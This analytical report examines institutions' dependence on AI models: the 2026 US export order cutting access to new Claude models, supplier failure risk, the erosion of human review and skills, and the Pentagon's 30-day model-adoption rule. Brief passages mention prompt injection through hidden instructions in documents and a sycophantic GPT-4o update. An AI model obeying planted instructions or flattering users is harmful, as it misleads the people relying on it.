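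A model could hardly become essential to running a platform in three days, and Legion could still use Opus 4.8. The claim about building the platform is more plausible, because programmers can switch to a better tool in an afternoon. Legion also feared permanently losing ground to competitors, but those that used Fable 5 lost it at the same time, so Legion fell behind only those that relied on other suppliers. One of Legion's lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was really about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a complaint that does not depend on how much Legion lost.

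The shutdown interrupted work in progress. Naomi Unkelos-Shpigel, a software engineering researcher at Braude College of Engineering in Israel, had used Fable 5 for about a day and a half. She told Ynet's *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test* that it had greatly sped up her research and that colleagues had solved problems that had held them up for years. A writer for the technology site ServeTheHome had a programming project "stopped in its tracks" because the Opus models were much less accurate at it. Both lost a recent gain but could go back to the tools they had used the week before.

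The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, was evaluating the two models when it lost access, and it could not use an older model instead because it needed to examine the new ones. The European Union lost access to Mythos within days of obtaining it after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Security experts argued in an open letter that the US government had taken the best models away from the people defending computer systems. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired as a result.

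The damage that most resembles dependence happened in unattended software. Some customers had set their automated work to use whichever Anthropic model was newest, so it moved to Fable 5 when that model appeared and stopped when the model was shut off. Mayur Upadhyaya, chief executive of the technology firm APIContext, said in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* that many organisations had suffered such "silent failures" that weekend. He was recounting a conversation with a manager at a large cloud company, and gave no names or numbers. The mechanism is believable, though, and Greenberg Traurig had warned clients to check for it. Software pinned to Opus 4.8 would not have been affected.

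The June 2026 order is therefore good evidence that access can end in an evening, but weak evidence of how much that would harm an institution that had built its work around the model. The model was three days old, so almost nobody had retrained staff, rewritten procedures or given up another way of working for it. The order would have been far more disruptive if it had covered Opus 4.8 and the other older models, on which customers had already built their systems.

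### When everyone loses the same model

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause disables several systems at once, as when a power cut stops both a pump and its backup. AI models create this risk because one supplier provides the same model to many institutions. An insurer whose own server breaks can send urgent claims to a partner firm, but if the insurer loses a model that the partner also uses, the partner has the same problem. Buying a model through two cloud companies does not remove the risk, since the June order removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all of them.

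Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of the firm IO, told SC Media UK that many businesses rely on models from a small number of providers and have rarely tested what they would do without them. In June, customers could fall back on older Claude models. If a whole supplier went down, its customers would all turn to the few remaining ones at once, and those might not have enough computing power to serve them.

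A second supplier is the obvious protection, but how much it helps depends on whether the two fail for separate reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each is unavailable on 2% of days. If their failures are independent, both are down together on 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of days, about one day in seven years. Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's outage days come from a cause that hits both. That cause takes both down on 0.2% of days, and their separate failures coincide on another 0.018 × 0.018, or about 0.03%. The total of 0.23% is nearly six times as high, or almost one day a year, even though each supplier is as reliable as before.

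For American suppliers, the government is one such shared cause. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, warned in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* that officials could also treat future models from OpenAI and Google as security risks and cut off access to them. Anthropic argued that applying the June standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. That is a good argument against the order, but if it is right, a rival American model may be a poor fallback, because the same standard would remove both.

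A second American supplier still protects against many other problems, including server faults, model retirements, price rises and contract disputes such as the Pentagon's with Anthropic. Institutions outside the United States are more exposed, because a foreign government controls their access and owes them no explanation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that the June order will push other countries towards national and open-weight models.

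### Models that suppliers hold back

An institution can also have to wait for a model that its supplier has finished but not released. On 26 June, the day the government eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said that it had limited the preview at the government's request, had told officials who the partners were, and planned a general release in the coming weeks. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in Fortune, describe a stricter arrangement in which the government had to clear each customer first. In either case, a company that had planned a project around the new model could not tell when it would get access.

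Anthropic has limited its Mythos models to approved partners since it released the first one in April. It released Mythos 5.1 on the same terms on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test the model beforehand. Anthropic did not explain why. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few days earlier and had let the institute test it first, so the US government had evidently not blocked such testing altogether.

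On 30 November Anthropic went further and announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the decision, also proposes laws that would require testing and audits and limit the speed of AI development. If Congress passed such laws, customers might face delays from every American supplier.

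Waiting for a new model is much easier than losing one, because work that runs on the old model continues. A pause may help offices that are slow to adjust, like the one in the earlier example that did worse by adopting every new version. Waiting mainly hurts institutions whose competitors or attackers have a better model, either because they are approved partners or because they use another supplier.

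A long pause could also last past November 2027, the earliest Anthropic could retire Claude Fable 5.2 under its retirement schedule. If no successor were generally available by then, the company would have to keep the old model running or leave its customers to find another supplier.

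## Staff cuts, fading skills and human review

Institutions that worry about AI errors usually promise that a person will check the work. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" for the government because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The department lost 21% of its workforce in 2025, according to *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* (Gustin and Aldhous, 2026, Inside Climate News).

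Rojas was one official talking mostly about network security, and his remark does not show how much AI work the department leaves unchecked. But an institution can get into this position without deciding to. It cuts staff, hands more work to AI because it is short of people, and then has too few people to check the AI's work.

### What a reviewer can catch

Reviewers are most useful for catching mistakes that look right. Rojas proposed giving AI agents as few privileges as possible, and letting them run without a person only on networks that the agency had analysed and was monitoring continuously. Those controls limit the damage an agent can do, and they would probably expose one that opened files unrelated to its task. They would rarely detect that an agent had misread a farmer's insurance form and entered the wrong acreage in the correct box, an error that someone who knows crop insurance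 might catch.

Officials from other agencies at the conference described their approaches. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep people in the loop. The National Institutes of Health was building a system to apply its data and spending policies to every AI tool. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only selected models, so that its staff know what to expect, and monitors them continuously. The State Department teaches new diplomats which tools to use and when not to use them. The Library of Congress runs trials, but its staff propose more than it can support. Apart from Phogat's, these approaches cover how AI tools are chosen, used and monitored, rather than the review of individual answers. Will does not report how many answers a person reads.

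The main federal rules, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, do not require a person to read every AI output. They set conditions for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test a system before using it this way, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight that suits the use. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and they do not cover national security systems. An agency could probably follow Rojas's advice for routine network maintenance without breaking the rules, but doing so for decisions about who receives a benefit would be harder.

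Having a reviewer does not guarantee a careful review. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of software developers, found that only 25.0% thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Almost all, 99.1%, had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, though programmers also approve one another's faulty code. Those who read carefully reported accepting faulty code less often. About one in ten developers with up to seven years' experience read every line, compared with half or more of those with at least eight. The results are self-reported and come from a little over 100 respondents, but they suggest that when an institution's most experienced staff leave, it loses a larger share of its careful checking than of its workforce.

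### Doctors working without the AI they were used to

The best-known evidence that AI weakens existing skills comes from four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and removes them. In late 2021 the clinics installed software that marks suspicious areas on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

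*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall was similar in size after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

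This comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes at the time, of which there were many. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that doctors might have found fewer growths simply because they were tired or hurried. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The two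 clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as would be expected if their first-period rates had been high by chance.

Patients were allocated to days with and without AI only after the software arrived, so the allocation cannot rule out other causes of the fall in detection since then. A stronger design would have followed similar doctors who never received the software through the same months. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found before it arrived. Lost skill could explain this if the software made up only part of the loss. A change in workload or in the kind of patient could also explain it, since either could lower detection on days with and without AI.

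A later Norwegian trial tested what happened once doctors stopped using AI altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed each doctor through a period without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
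| When researchers measured unaided skill again | While doctors still used AI on other days | After the clinics had removed the AI |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided rate before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Unaided rate afterwards | 22.4% | 30.0% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear after the AI is removed. That is plausible, and it would matter a great deal to an institution planning a fallback, but the trial does not settle it. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last periods, which could hide a loss of skill, and some performed very few examinations in the last period. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error only just excludes a fall as large as the Polish one. The AI had not raised their detection rate, so they may never have relied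 on it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classifies the Polish finding as a signal, meaning that the study's design leaves room for other explanations. Sánchez is equally cautious about most evidence of harm, including a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI.

### Programmers who learn with AI

People can also fail to develop skills. This is a separate risk because it affects those who will be reviewers in five years, and nobody notices a loss. The experiments on this are stronger evidence than the colonoscopy studies because researchers randomly assigned access to AI.

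Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python code library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete answer, and the other half had only instructions and web search. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and it scored 17% lower on a quiz that everyone then took without AI. The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code does not work. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and fixing them probably helped those programmers learn.

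Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may have been more skilled or more motivated programmers. The study lasted about an hour per person, and none of the programmers had a job that depended on knowing Trio.

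Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern:

- In Bergh and Vassar (2026), *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, 55 students wrote short programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs against 69%, but remembered less about them, both immediately (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). The gap did not widen, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less at the start and not to have forgotten faster.
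- Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a small game. Those with an agent that edited the code directly did better at first than those with a chatbot that gave only general hints, but understood their own programs much less. Novices with the agent submitted work as accurate as the experts'. An employer looking only at finished work could not have told which of them was able to check it.
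- *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) moved away from programming. In one of its experiments, 349 people solved fractions with GPT-5 beside them and 318 without, and then everyone tried three more problems unaided.

AI use does not always weaken skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a supervised experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations kept the gain, while those who had asked for finished text did not. In a trial with about 1,000 school pupils, an ordinary chatbot lowered later exam scores by 17%, but a version that gave hints caused no detectable loss. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is weakening skills across a whole population, because records covering millions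 of users show what people produced with AI, not what they can do without it.

### A bank that reversed its job cuts

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot that talks to callers. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, said calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

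In August the bank withdrew the cuts. It said that its assessment had not adequately considered everything relevant to the business, that the jobs were not redundant, and that it had apologised to the staff. They could keep their jobs, move to other roles in the bank, or leave.

The announcement, the dispute and the reversal are documented, but whether calls rose or fell is unconfirmed because the bank and the union gave competing accounts. The bank admitted a mistake about staffing but did not say that the bot had failed. Its own figure of 2,000 calls a week looks like a weak reason for the cuts, since that is about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 staff. People who spend their day on the phone normally take many more, though the 45 may have had other duties.

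Klarna, a Swedish payments company, changed course more slowly. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. This was the company's own estimate, not the number of employees it had dismissed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

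Both companies could reverse their decisions fairly easily. The Australian bank did so within weeks, while the people it needed still knew the job, and companies can hire for customer service work. Callers also complain when nobody answers. An office that removes the people who check its internal documents may get no complaints for months, and by then the former checkers may have other jobs.

### How the losses combine

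Within a year, an office can run short of reviewers, its staff can get out of practice and its model can change. Staff cuts can also remove the people who test a system before anyone uses it, as they did at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in 2025. The example below returns, with invented numbers, to the claims office that uses a model to sort 1,000 forms a day.

At first the model gets 50 forms a day wrong. Staff check every form and notice 80% of the mistakes. Then half the reviewers leave, and those who remain can check only half the forms. After some months of mostly agreeing with the model, they notice 60% of the mistakes in the forms they check. The supplier then replaces the model with one that gets only 30 forms a day wrong. The reviewers had learned where the old version tended to go wrong, but the new one goes wrong elsewhere, and they notice 40% of the mistakes in the forms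 they check.

| Stage | Mistakes per day | Mistakes staff correct | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review by practised staff | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Half the reviewers leave | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| The rest lose practice | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| A new, more accurate version arrives | 30 | 6 | 24 |

Fewer mistakes get through with the new version than just before it arrived, but still more than twice as many as at the start, even though the model is now much more accurate. With its weakened review, the office would get back to missing ten a day only if the model made no more than about 12 mistakes a day.

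Corrections also fall from 40 a day to six. A manager who judged the model by how often staff correct it would greatly overestimate its improvement, and might see a reason to cut the remaining reviewers.

Most of the damage in this example comes from losing staff rather than skill. That result depends on the chosen numbers, but it fits the evidence, because fewer staff can check fewer forms, while it is still uncertain how much established skills fade. The example also assumes that the remaining staff choose which forms to check at random. They would catch more if they could tell which forms were risky, but that takes the experience the office is losing.

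### Skills that people can safely give up

Few people now regret that office workers cannot do long division quickly, and the same could be true of much of the work that AI takes over. The best support for this view is a Swedish trial, described by Sánchez, that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening supported by AI. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which would have revealed missed cases, were no more common with AI. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, but it is much better evidence than most institutions have when they cut reviewing work.

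Human review can also add less than its defenders assume. In another trial Sánchez discusses, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If that result held in practice, a person who could overrule the model would often make the answer worse. But this was one experiment using prepared case descriptions, and with real patients doctors have to work out which facts are relevant. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, however, so the case for using them without human review is probably stronger now on some tasks.

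The reply works for tasks where someone without the skill can measure the result. In breast screening, for example, missed cancers eventually appear in hospital records. It also works for transcribing meetings, converting files and sorting routine post, because mistakes are noticed quickly and do little harm, and people could take the work back within days. It works poorly where an error can stay hidden for years, such as a wrongly refused benefit that nobody appeals, or where people would have to take over at once, as in combat. British tank crews in 1941 had no time to relearn how to work with infantry.

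It also fits badly where people need the skill to check the AI. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact commands to matter less, but think that anyone who supervises AI-written code must still be able to read it, debug it and understand the ideas behind it. An institution may find it hard to keep these skills while letting memory for commands go, because people often learn both from the same work. In the experiment, the programmers who were best at debugging had written the code and made the mistakes themselves.

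## The Pentagon's 30-day rule and the case for adopting quickly

An institution that wants every new model soon after its release has to check each one just as quickly. In January 2026 the Pentagon set a target of deploying new models within 30 days of release, less than eight months after it cut most of the civilian posts in the office that oversees its weapons tests. Critics say it is adopting AI faster than it can judge whether the AI works. Advocates of speed reply that a military or government that falls behind on AI takes a greater risk than one that makes mistakes with it.

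### What the rule requires

In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) directed its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". Defense Secretary Hegseth, who signed the strategy, made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Under Secretary Emil Michael said the department had never used AI to its full potential.

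Under this wording, the office must make deployment possible within 30 days, but no unit has to switch models within a month. Hegseth did not specify which tests a model must pass first. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department had to remove "blockers", and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. He also told staff that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

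The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, applied a similar policy to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. They must make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay". They had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their procurement so they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the memorandum mandates deployment within a month, but the memorandum's public text contains no such deadline. The 30-day limit comes from the January strategy.

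Trump's memorandum also requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, and gives officials the same 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would rule out silent updates, and it addresses the fear behind the Pentagon's move away from Claude. Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump did not name an office to do the testing or direct any money to it.

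### Who would check the models

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen the testing of American weapons for more than four decades. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and gave officials seven days to end its contractors' support. He wrote in *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025) that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year.

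Sources differ on the size of the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff beforehand, 82 of them civilians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists authorised civilian posts by unit in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and these total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the starting figure at 126. On any of these counts, the office lost well over half its civilian posts, and it had regained 15 by January.

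The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of the drop came from the Pentagon cancelling some programmes and merging others, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Staff whose office has been cut have a reason to say this, but GAO also concluded that the office could oversee less than before.

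The office was built to deal with weapons, so these cuts are not a direct measure of the Pentagon's ability to test language models. Kane and Chaudhry report that a responsible AI team inside the Chief Digital and AI Office took on the testing of language models. The team began to build clearer testing processes in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a buyout programme and an order to return to in-person work. They conclude that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required, and that the department relies on suppliers' benchmarks.

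This may be slightly too strong, because before the dispute with Anthropic, Pentagon evaluators tested each new Claude model on prompts that imitated real work. But they were testing only one supplier's models then, and on 1 May 2026 the department raised the number of suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Suppliers' own results are a poor substitute for the department's own tests, because the supplier chooses the tasks and profits from a good score. Even an honest supplier can miss a fault, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

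### Security approval and capability tests

Software needs an "authority to operate" before it can run on a government network. Kane and Chaudhry estimate that one authorisation takes 12 to 18 months. Claude Opus 4.1 was available from Anthropic for a year, so a review that slow could outlast the model it covered. None of the Pentagon decision-makers surveyed in mid-2026 reported an approval in less than six months. Congress has told the armed services to accept one another's approvals, but a second service often repeats the whole review.

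Security reviewers check whether software endangers the network by looking at who can log in, where the data goes and how an attacker might get through. Capability testers check whether it does its job, under what conditions, and how it fails. A model can pass either review and fail the other. For example, a secure model may still mistake trucks for tanks.

The difference between evidence of security and evidence of accuracy matters most when a supplier replaces one version of a model with another. If the new version runs on the same servers with the same permissions, much of the security evidence still applies, but the accuracy evidence does not. Kane and Chaudhry therefore want the Pentagon to give fast-changing models provisional security approval and monitor them continuously. They would keep a separate, independent capability test that officials could not relax to save time.

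The two kinds of check overlap because a model's behaviour can itself be a security weakness. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that the model will read, and testers have to look for this weakness again in every version. The government is also building tests of how dangerous models are. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that Trump ordered a classified process on 2 June for measuring models' ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. A commander could not infer from a high score on that measure whether the model can read a satellite image.

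### Maven's 60% and the analysts' 84%

The most widely repeated comparison of military AI with military analysts comes from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. In Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (28 February 2024), the presenter reported that people at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Experts had told Manson that Maven's accuracy could fall to 30% in snow or cloud, or when it searched for a new type of object. Much of the US military's imagery came from the Middle East, where snow is rare.

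The claim grew broader as others repeated it. In April 2024, an *NYT* news report on Maven in Ukraine (York, 2024) still applied the figures to tanks. A newsletter article, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, applied them to "objects", as did Kane and Chaudhry in August 2026. Tanks are large and distinctive, so the figures may not hold for people or ordinary vehicles.

The podcast does not give the number of images or the false-alarm rate, which is how often Maven marked something as a tank when it was not one. For a civilian driving a lorry, that rate matters more than the 60%. The figures also describe image-recognition software from before the Pentagon connected language models to Maven.

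Even a true gap of 24 points would not prove that Maven was useless. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs most of Maven, told Bloomberg that its biggest advantage was the number of images it could process. Suppose analysts have time to examine 100 images that contain a tank and find 84 of the tanks, while Maven scans 1,000 such images and finds 600. Somebody then has to spend time checking what Maven has marked.

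Checking Maven's output has become harder as the system has become faster. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official's estimate that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000. At ten minutes each, checking 5,000 targets would take officers about 100 eight-hour shifts every day. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's warning that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding.

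Nobody has published a newer comparison, although a basic one would not need to be large. By the formula used for the claims office, about 50 images for each side would reveal a gap of 24 points, while distinguishing 84% from 80% would take about 1,440 for each side. Establishing what each image shows is harder, but it is easier in a training exercise because the Army knows where its tanks are.

### The case that delay is the greater danger

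Plummer warns against adopting AI too early. The best argument against adopting it too late is in *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), published by the research group Forethought.

Vaintrob starts from the government's duty to oversee companies. If companies use AI and regulators do not, AI firms and their systems could take increasingly important actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise. Officials could not fix this in an emergency, because they would first have to hire and vet specialists, train staff and replace old computer systems. And if AI improves at an accelerating rate, a government that stays two years behind falls further behind in capability every year.

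Slow adoption can also create dependence. Officials without experience of AI cannot easily compare products, oversee a supplier or build anything themselves, so they are more exposed to a company that wants special treatment. Pressure to automate keeps growing while agencies wait, and after a crisis or a conspicuous failure they may adopt AI in a rush and skip testing. By then the systems will be more powerful, and the government may have fewer suppliers to choose from and so less bargaining power. Agencies that start now can build expertise while mistakes do less harm.

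Plumb and Horowitz (2025), former Pentagon officials who worked on AI policy, argue in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that the side that adopts AI more widely will win the military AI race between the United States and China. They point to tools that draft contracts in hours instead of weeks, and to command software that reached a first usable version in 18 months and worldwide use six months later. They also warn that a shrinking Pentagon could end up with too few people to keep working as it does now and without the AI it needs to change.

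History offers support for adopting quickly. Kreps (2025) recalls in *AI on the Frontline* that laser-guided bombs worked in Vietnam but took years to become central to American operations, partly because of long testing and disputes between the services. According to Steckler, hundreds of soldiers and marines died in Iraq and Afghanistan because mine-resistant vehicles were supplied several years late. A count of accidents caused by hasty adoption would leave out these deaths.

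Steckler, a former Army aviation officer writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, uses autonomous drones as a case study of what slows the military's adoption of new technology. He finds eight kinds of barrier: unsolved technical problems, resistance to change, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, testing, difficulty fitting new tools into units, and the time people take to make decisions. A major war would quickly remove much of the bureaucracy and political resistance, but it could not quickly supply missing components or retrain the force. Ukraine received its first F-16 fighters 15 months after the United States agreed to send them, and took several more months to use them well. Steckler therefore warns that it may be too late to adapt once a major war begins.

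### Early adoption and the newest version

These are strong arguments against being years behind or leaving AI to a few enthusiasts, but much weaker arguments for a 30-day limit. The department would address nearly all of these concerns if three million Pentagon staff worked competently with a four-month-old model, and few of them if a handful of offices had the newest model and everyone else had none. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the rule, also think that military competition depends on how broadly a force uses a capability.

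Vaintrob's argument also applies least to the Pentagon, because Vaintrob pays particular attention to civilian agencies, which lag furthest. Plumb and Horowitz say that China's adoption is accelerating but give no measure of it, so their article cannot show how much a delay of a few months would matter. A delay would matter most in cyber defence, where attackers may already be using the latest models.

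A short limit also takes up testers' and users' time. Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn. At that pace, testers with 30 days for each model would usually have had two or three Google models to examine at once, in addition to any from other suppliers.

The critics have to answer two objections. The first is that testing can waste years. Northrop Grumman's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew a year after the Navy ordered it, but the Navy took another six years to clear it for operations, in 2019, and decided to give it up in 2024. The second is that testing can fail to prevent a disaster. The Patriot missile system had been tested for decades when its crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, killing three airmen. The crews had learned to trust the system's automatic mode and could not question it when its assumptions stopped holding.

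Testing can be fast under the right conditions. Ukraine cut the approval time for drones from one to two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". This works because the drones are cheap and their operators can see them fail, whereas someone reading a fluent but false AI summary may not notice anything wrong.

Steckler wants faster adoption but opposes gutting the test office, partly because troops avoid tools they do not trust. In 2024 the captain of an American warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen postponed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Vaintrob likewise recommends testing AI before deployment in high-stakes areas. The audit agency GAO argues in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a wider review of weapons programmes, that requiring mature technology could speed up delivery.

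Most of the disagreement is therefore about testing capacity. Thirty days is plenty for a team that already has cleared staff, secure computers and a set of tasks with known answers, because a model can work through 1,440 images in hours. It is far too short for a team that has to assemble these things first, because an engineer's security clearance alone takes most of a year. The rest of the disagreement is about what to do until the capacity exists. Hegseth would field the model anyway, while Kane and Chaudhry would keep it out of targeting until it had passed an independent test.

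### Office work and targeting

The January strategy sets the same limit for every kind of work, from drafting letters to choosing targets. The consequences of a mistake vary too much across these tasks for a single limit to make sense.

| Work | Who would notice a mistake | Can anyone undo it? | What should happen before a new version goes into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters, searching manuals | Usually the person who asked | Yes | A short regression test, which fits within 30 days |
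| Summarising intelligence | Perhaps nobody, unless an analyst reads the originals | Sometimes | A comparison with analysts' own summaries |
| Identifying targets | Perhaps nobody before the strike | No | Proof that it is at least as accurate as analysts, however long that takes |

Human approval of each strike is a weak reason to relax the last row. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that the system was wrong about 10% of the time, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each case. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

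But a rule that keeps new models out of targeting can also lead to deaths, because people make mistakes too. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) cites military researchers who traced about half of all incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012, before Maven existed, to misidentification. A new model should have to perform as well as the analysts it would assist, since requiring perfection would keep out systems that could reduce such errors.

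### Results since January

The strategy promised first demonstrations of its seven leading projects within six months, by 9 July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in mid-August that the Pentagon had missed the date and had said nothing about the projects' progress. Congress had also authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a committee to oversee it, but the department missed the deadlines for setting up all three.

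In the war with Iran, US forces used Maven with Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures show that AI made targeting faster, but not how many targets were correctly identified. Steckler judges that the extra speed did not bring strategic success. The worst known error of the campaign, a strike on a school that killed more than 150 people, is weak evidence against AI because, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases.

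Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody, inside or outside the programme, can say how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct. They cannot know what classified records contain, but no public record shows the number. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, explains why one may never appear. Forces often cannot establish afterwards what was really at a target, commanders have reasons to describe a strike as a success, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking.

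The Pentagon does not appear to have published how long each new model has taken to reach users, which would be the simplest test of the 30-day rule. Hegseth's strategy requires measures of deployment speed, use and effect on missions, and makes speed a focus of monthly reports on the leading projects. It does not list accuracy as a measure, so a model could score well on speed and use while giving wrong answers.

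## Adoption practices and the evidence for them

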